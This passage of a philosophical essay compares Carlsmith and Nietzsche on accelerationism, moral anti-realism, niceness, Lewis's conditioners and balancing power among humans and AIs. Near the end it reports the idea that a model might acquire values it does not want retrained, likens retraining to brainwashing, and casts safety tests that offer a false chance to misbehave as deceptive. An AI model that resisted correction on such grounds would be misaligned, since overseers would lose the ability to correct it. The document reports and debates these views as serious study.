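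Carlsmith sums up the most extreme form of accelerationism in an imagined creed: "The AI will be Strong, and my god is Strength." He objects that a believer would have to approve of any winner, even one who put people in prison camps and ovens. The winner could also be a blight of self-replicating grey goo that eats your mother, rather than Achilles in a golden chariot. Carlsmith suspects that few accelerationists apart from Land would go that far. He does not claim to know Land's work deeply, and he allows that in one piece Land may be better read as a nihilist, who thinks nothing is good, than as a believer in strength.

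In a footnote, Carlsmith separates two claims that he thinks admirers of strength often confuse: the prediction that strength will lead to things that are good for other reasons, and the value judgment that strength is good whatever it leads to. He tests them by asking what would follow if the Nazis were strong. Someone making the prediction can answer that strength would then be bad, but someone who replies that the Nazis *won't* be strong has avoided the question. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the first claim, because he thinks strength favours goodness in various ways, but he does not think the prediction can support the value judgment.

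Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and founded effective accelerationism, has described life as a fire that seeks out free energy and grows, and so helps the universe produce entropy, or disorder. Carlsmith says one could treat this as a prediction about where the universe is heading and plan accordingly, but that Verdon seems to want moral guidance from it. Carlsmith replies that if the aim is to side with the eventual winner, the winner is empty space, and that physics will lead there without anyone's help.

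Carlsmith's objection can't prove a worshipper of strength wrong, since on an anti-realist view no moral fact supports it. It is meant to show people what they have committed themselves to, since they may have done so without thinking about the victims. The objection also applies less to Nietzsche than to the worship of strength, because in the *Genealogy* the slaves' morality defeats that of the nobles, and Nietzsche did not admire it for winning.

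### Land's answer

Land's post "Against Orthogonality" bears directly on the distinction between power as a means and power as an end. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes its argument at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Orthogonality is the thesis that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about paperclips. Land begins with a point his opponents accept. Whatever an AI's final goal, it will have reason to preserve itself, work efficiently, acquire resources and be creative. The researcher Steve Omohundro had called these the basic AI drives.

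Land then claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He says that every final value in nature began as a useful means and developed until creatures pursued it for its own sake. He considers it unscientific to look outside nature for any higher purpose. If he is right, Yudkowsky cannot defend his interest in power by pointing to the good ends it serves, because those ends began as means. Land can therefore deny that there is any other real purpose by which to judge strength, without having to call strength good wherever it leads.

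Pollack finds it plausible that love, loyalty and justice all evolved because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But he says Land cannot know that a search for purposes beyond nature must fail. He also thinks Land's conclusion would not follow even if nature were all there is, because people would then be free to choose any goals they liked, including loving their neighbours, and would have no special obligation to maximise intelligence at the expense of humans. This second reply is good, and it doesn't depend on Pollack's sympathy for religion. A mother may love her child because such love once spread her ancestors' genes, but she doesn't sit up with the child at night in order to spread her own.

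A commenter on Pollack's post, Uriel Fiori, pointed to a further argument of Land's, which he summarised as "intelligence survives". On this argument, even people who do not care about intelligence for its own sake would do well to favour it. Carlsmith's distinction applies here too. If minds devoted to their own improvement will outcompete all others, that is a reason to prepare for them, and perhaps to stop anyone from building them, but not a reason to be pleased.

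Land does not promise that everything will turn out well, either. Carlsmith quotes a passage about the French writer Georges Bataille, probably from Land's *The Thirst for Annihilation*, in which all energy must finally be spent without purpose and life fulfils its destiny in death. Carlsmith finds it odd that accelerationists consider their outlook optimistic. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that the investor Marc Andreessen has named Land a patron saint of "techno-optimism", but that Land would firmly deny being an optimist.

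### The good kind of power

Carlsmith ends the essay by returning to Yudkowsky, whose concern about AI he shares. Yudkowsky doesn't worship strength, but he wants human hearts to be strong and in control, because he trusts neither Nature nor minds that have not inherited human values. Carlsmith notes how easily people call this the good kind of power when they, or those who share their values, hold it. He thinks they should worry about it as they would about anyone else's bid for control, especially since humans and paperclippers are so alike in the story. The next essay in the series takes up the economist Robin Hanson's version of that worry. Hanson worries that people who write about AI risk treat AIs as alien others and want too much control over the values that will steer the future.

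## Where the two views part on value and control

Panickssery and Carlsmith don't discuss each other in these essays, so this comparison sets Panickssery's account of Nietzsche beside Carlsmith's own beliefs, and neither writer has endorsed it. Nietzsche denies that there are moral facts, and Carlsmith doubts that there are any. But they disagree sharply about whose lives matter and what powerful people may do to the values of others.

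### What anti-realism leaves standing

In "Loving a world you don't trust", the last essay of his series, Carlsmith calls anti-realism "by far my best-guess view" but says he is less confident of it than some deep atheists he knows. He thinks the strongest objection to realism is that nobody can explain how people would come to know moral facts. But mathematics and consciousness raise similar puzzles, and a good answer there might help the moral realist too. He therefore wants people to remain able to discover a moral truth if there is one.

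Carlsmith doubts that hard thinking would lead every mind to the same morality, and explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2024. He thinks moral philosophers start from their intuitions and make them consistent. A paperclipper that did the same would start from intuitions about paperclips, and he can't see how it would arrive at human morality. Nietzsche's doctrine of types has a similar consequence, because it traces a philosopher's conclusions to the kind of person he already was.

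Carlsmith said that if moral truth attracted every mind, AIs would keep resisting attempts to train them towards evil. He predicted that they would instead be malleable. Patel had heard from researchers that raw language models, not yet trained to refuse, were oddly reluctant to help make bombs. Carlsmith agreed that it would be very interesting if all AIs converged on one morality. But these models learn from human writing, so their reluctance could come from human morality rather than from moral facts.

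Some realists believe that if there are no moral facts, nothing matters. Carlsmith answered them with a thought experiment in which a fairy who knows whether moral realism is true offers you a deal. She pays you $100 if it is true, and burns you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false. Carlsmith advises refusing the deal.

Some arithmetic shows why this is awkward for the realist. Suppose he gives realism a probability of *p* and thinks that, without moral facts, the burning would be as bad as losing *L* dollars. On average, he gains from the deal if 100*p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If nothing matters in a world without moral facts, *L* is zero, and he should accept as long as realism has any chance of being true. If he is 99 per cent sure of realism and still refuses, he must think the burning would be worse than losing $9,900 even without moral facts, so he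 doesn't really believe that nothing would matter.

He could reply that he meant only that without moral facts he would have no way to work out what matters, so he acts as if they exist. His refusal still shows that he has at least one conviction that doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist. A better reply is that many people would turn down a deal of this form even if the fairy paid out whenever two plus two made four. Their refusal may come from a horror of gambling with children's lives and reveal little about metaethics.

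The case has little force against Nietzsche, who never thought that caring about something required moral facts. It even helps him, because if Carlsmith can go on loving his family without moral facts, Nietzsche can go on admiring Goethe without them. Each would then be defending what Panickssery, in *Nietzsche's Morality in Plain English*, calls "evaluative taste".

The case also doesn't show that Nietzsche should care about the hundred children. The fairy threatens the person she is talking to as well, so even a complete egoist would refuse. If she threatened only the children, a Nietzschean who refused might care about strangers, or might care only that some of the children could become geniuses. One who accepted would horrify nearly everybody, but Carlsmith's argument would not show that he had made a mistake, because it is about whether people keep their values when they give up realism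 and doesn't help them choose among values.

An appeal to consistency might not move such a person either. In another essay, Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist should keep trying to make her ethics systematic once this becomes uncomfortable, since she doesn't think it brings her closer to any objective truth. Nietzsche could ask a critic the same question if the critic said that consistency required him to extend his concern for Goethe to everyone.

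The fairy example gives some comfort about the nihilism Nietzsche feared, because hardly anyone's love for their family depends on a theory of ethics. But Nietzsche worried about what would happen to a whole culture as its beliefs decayed. A choice someone makes in a moment, with values she already has, is poor evidence about that.

### The higher type and everybody else

Panickssery's Nietzsche puts the higher type first. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is the paperclipper), Carlsmith instead defends niceness, which means giving the preferences of others some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, he thinks that is a reason not to kill them, even for someone who has no use for aliens. He does not think every preference should count equally, since that would include the preferences of sadists.

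Carlsmith points out that in theory a paperclipper has a lot in common with a utilitarian. A utilitarian with unlimited power would have reason to break people down and use their atoms to produce pleasure more efficiently. The problem comes from judging the whole world by how much of one favoured thing it contains. Nietzsche's perfectionism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, also judges by results, although the result it values is human excellence. It gives ordinary people's wishes no weight of their own. Nietzsche was content to leave the herd its morality and did not propose conquest for the sake of great individuals like Goethe, but his theory of value would not have ruled it out.

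To show what niceness requires, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and spend their own money filling their garages and gardens with boxes of paperclips. A liberal has no complaint against them, just as he has none against stamp collectors or Mormons. Carlsmith then supposes that the sect prospers honestly until most of the future's resources will go towards paperclips, while everyone else keeps their rights and an ample place to live. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but quite different from murder or invasion. He would compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies, but he doesn't think its different values would justify the force he would use against an invader.

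A society that tolerates the paperclip sect can easily accommodate someone like Goethe. Nietzsche's higher type is solitary and devoted to one large project, and liberal rights protect exactly that sort of life. A composer, for example, mostly needs to be left alone. To this extent, the two views conflict less than they seem to.

They conflict more over how to bring up children. Carlsmith told Patel that free speech and democracy can't survive "arbitrarily vicious citizens", so people must also raise their children to value truth and be compassionate and decent. Nietzsche feared that such an upbringing would teach the gifted to prefer comfort to great work. Rights can't settle this disagreement, because a child absorbs a culture before she can use her rights against it. But Carlsmith needs most citizens to be compassionate, and Nietzsche objected only to what compassion did to a few. A parent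 could teach a child to be decent to others without teaching her that comfort is the point of life.

Carlsmith also wants to "leave no one behind". He thinks space holds so much matter and energy that many different value systems could each be almost fully satisfied with a small share. He likes being nice when it requires little sacrifice, and hopes that others, including AIs, will treat him the same way. He admits that the trade-offs would be harder if resources were much scarcer.

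This works best for wants that can be satisfied. Someone can have a garden and a long life without taking them from anybody else. But a person who wants to stand above others can't share that position with them, however many galaxies there are. The nobles in Nietzsche's *Genealogy* wanted excellence of this kind. The will to power doesn't stop at a fixed amount either, although a person who exercises it through sculpture or music needs very little of the universe. Carlsmith could therefore easily accommodate Nietzsche's artists, but he may not be able to accommodate the conquerors.

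Carlsmith extends his generosity to AIs. Yudkowsky once proposed that a well-aligned AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better. Carlsmith asks why the process should consult only humans. If people already share the world with intelligent AIs whose interests matter morally, he thinks the process should plausibly include them too. Excluding them for not being human would be prejudice in favour of a species. If the reason were that their values differ, the same reasoning would also exclude many humans, and perhaps everyone except the programmers.

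Carlsmith does not think this tolerance is enough for a good future. Everyone could respect property and obey the law while love, beauty and even consciousness disappeared. Somebody who cares about these things needs enough power to keep them going. Nietzsche might have agreed that a peaceful world could be worthless, since he thought great art made existence worth its suffering. But Carlsmith would count the happiness of ordinary people among the things worth keeping.

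### What strength is for

Carlsmith's last essay praises qualities that an admirer of Nietzsche would recognise. He uses "black", from the colour scheme of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, for power and effectiveness. He says he values strength, health, energy and discipline, and he wants people to see the difference between excellence and incompetence. He excludes cruelty, contempt and the kind of black that "wants power and domination for its sake".

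Carlsmith thinks strength matters because caring about something means trying to succeed at it. A person who says she wants to help others but never checks whether she is helping seems to him to lack something. His examples include the Second World War memorial in Washington, where each of four thousand gold stars stands for a hundred American soldiers who died. Nietzsche thought care for others often got in the way of strength, while Carlsmith thinks people who care about others need more strength.

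The two also differ about suffering. Carlsmith insists that bad things can be simply bad, without being profound or sacred as well. He would get rid of cancer and dementia without looking for their hidden contribution to life. Nietzsche's ideal person wants even the suffering to happen again.

Carlsmith comes closest to that ideal in his discussion of Prior Walter, the hero of Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Prior has AIDS, and the angels tell him that death would be a mercy. He demands more life anyway and returns to earth and his illness. He hates the disease but loves the world that contains it. Carlsmith admires this loyalty, but only up to a point. He says a person could love the people in hell, but could not love hell itself without betraying her own heart, and should at least destroy it. By contrast, someone who wanted every event to return would have to want the hellish ones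 back too.

### Lewis's charge of tyranny

In the interview segment he called "Nietzsche, C.S. Lewis, and AI", Patel quoted the line from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* in which man is a rope stretched between the animal and the overman. He thought Nietzsche and Lewis had both been remarkably far-sighted about a future in which people could create beings that were different from them and perhaps better. Carlsmith replied that he had "a much better grip" on Lewis and talked about him instead, so he neither accepted nor rejected Patel's suggestion that Nietzsche foresaw something like advanced AI. That suggestion also relies on the idea of the overman, which Panickssery considers a poor guide to Nietzsche's thought.

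Lewis predicted that because science gives people control over nature, and people are part of nature, science would eventually give some people control over others. In *The Abolition of Man*, he imagined a generation that could decide the values of everyone born after it. A few hundred planners within that generation, whom he called the conditioners, would hold the power. Carlsmith explains in *On the abolition of man* that people who aligned a very powerful AI might be in much the same position.

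Lewis was a moral realist and used the word "Tao" for the objective moral law that he thought all cultures had recognised. He gave the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he thinks is true, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. If he doesn't believe it but teaches it because it is useful, he is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Lewis concluded that only an objective law can bind both rulers and ruled, and that without belief in it all rule is tyranny.

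Lewis also made a prediction about how the conditioners would behave. He doubted whether history offers one example of a man who stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it benevolently, in a line quoted in Lex Christianorum's *Nature's Vengeance* (2010). This is hard to test, because anyone can say that a benevolent ruler had kept that part of traditional morality. Carlsmith doesn't think Lewis's argument depends on the prediction.

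Lewis's criticism applies more naturally to Nietzsche than to Carlsmith. One reader of Panickssery's essay argued that Nietzsche most respected people who created new values, and leaders who made those values the basis of a religion or civilisation. If so, Nietzsche admired something close to what Lewis feared. Under the doctrine of types, people's constitutions limit what such leaders could achieve by teaching, but a science that could redesign those constitutions would remove that limit.

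### How far Carlsmith's replies succeed

Carlsmith first points out that even if the absence of an objective morality made people tyrants, that would not show that one exists. Lewis also does not say what an anti-realist should do. His argument applies to any parent who teaches a child about right and wrong, so an anti-realist who took it seriously could hardly raise children.

Carlsmith then distinguishes creating a person from changing one. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make paperclips. You can divert it to another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. By doing so, you choose the values of a future person, but you don't break into Alice's house and alter her brain while she sleeps. Carlsmith thinks most decisions affecting distant generations are more like creating Bob than altering Alice, because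 they change who will be born.

Carlsmith thinks Bob is also free. Suppose you give Bob a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. He can think for as long as he likes, and nobody forces him. This view is compatibilism, which holds that a choice can be free even if earlier events fully explain it. Earlier events would explain Bob's choice just as well if natural processes had produced him, so it is hard to see why having a deliberate creator should make him less free.

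Even if Bob is free, his creator may have wronged him. Carlsmith describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Like Bob, the copies are glad to exist and choose freely according to their values. Something is still badly wrong, but asking the copies won't reveal it, because the dictator has made sure of their answer. Bob's example therefore shows that shaping future values isn't always tyrannical, but it doesn't provide a test for when it is.

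Current AI training doesn't fit the example well. Developers adjust a model's internal connections over and over rather than creating a finished mind in one step, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a model could acquire values along the way that it doesn't want changed. Further training would then resemble brainwashing Alice. Patel raised a related worry about tests in which developers give an AI a false opportunity to misbehave. He compared them to Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign, which invited criticism and then punished the critics. Carlsmith replied that people should notice such resemblances but also remember that the AIs might really be dangerous.

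For minds that already exist, Carlsmith relies on familiar norms about whether someone has consented, understands what is happening and is free to leave, and about how the influence works. He is willing to hear thought experiments from people who want to change his moral views, but does not want them to rewire his brain. He makes an exception for defence. He thinks you may fire a dart that makes a Nazi permanently kind if that is the only way to stop him from killing five children, but not fire it at a neighbour who is peacefully stacking paperclips.

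Lewis could answer that these are only Carlsmith's preferences, and that a conditioner with different ones has no reason to follow them. This is true, and Nietzsche's higher type, who treats other people as means to his work, could be such a conditioner. A realist could at least tell him that he was wrong. But a moral law wouldn't stop a conditioner who didn't believe in it, and believing in one hasn't always made people gentle. As Carlsmith says, even if there were true values, it wouldn't follow that anyone could force them on others. Lewis is right that anti-realists can't appeal to a law above both ruler and ruled, but wrong to conclude that they must behave like tyrants.

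### Balancing power among different values

If nobody can count on powerful people to have the right values, it makes sense to limit how much power any of them can get. Carlsmith reaches this conclusion by a different argument in *An even deeper atheism*, where he applies Yudkowsky's fear of slightly wrong values to humans. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future, people lose their capacity for boredom and repeat one perfect experience forever. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with that future, so by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclippers. Two goals that call for similar actions in ordinary life may call for completely different ones once someone has the power to pursue them to extremes.

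Someone who followed the argument to the end could not trust even her future self, who might read a book and change her mind. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, but he thinks it shows that much of the danger comes from imagining one agent with total control. Existing societies manage without identical values because no one in them has that much power.

Carlsmith told Patel that people should not accept that there will be a dictator and just try to pick the right one. As AI makes people more capable, he would like them all to gain together, in an arrangement with no single point of failure. This is a better answer to Lewis than the example of Bob, because it doesn't require the powerful to be good. It also gives a reason to resist a Nietzschean who thinks his greatness entitles him to rule.

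If life is will to power, as Nietzsche says in the passage Carlsmith quotes from *Beyond Good and Evil*, a balance of power lasts only until the next attempt to upset it. Carlsmith can hope for something more stable because he thinks many agents want power only as a means and could be satisfied. He also warns that spreading power around is not enough. Humans might not survive in a world full of AIs that wanted staples or thumbtacks, even if it had no dictator. So people who care about anything else need some power of their own to protect it.

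In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) offers some grounds for hope. Although the universe seems indifferent to people, he finds it astonishing that small creatures can understand it and make parts of it safe, with the help of immune systems, courts and armies. He calls his outlook "optimistic cosmism". He also wonders whether friendliness is merely a quirk of evolution on earth, though he suggests in a footnote that it might emerge wherever evolution runs for long enough. If it is a quirk, we shouldn't expect an AI to become friendly unaided.

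Nielsen says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his optimism. It also poses a problem for Carlsmith's proposal. Tolerance has practical advantages for rivals of roughly equal strength because each would lose a lot by fighting, but an AI vastly stronger than everyone else would lose very little. Carlsmith expects there may be a period before any AI is that strong when humans and AIs are more evenly matched. He would like to use it to offer AIs with different values a fair enough share of the future that they have reason to cooperate.
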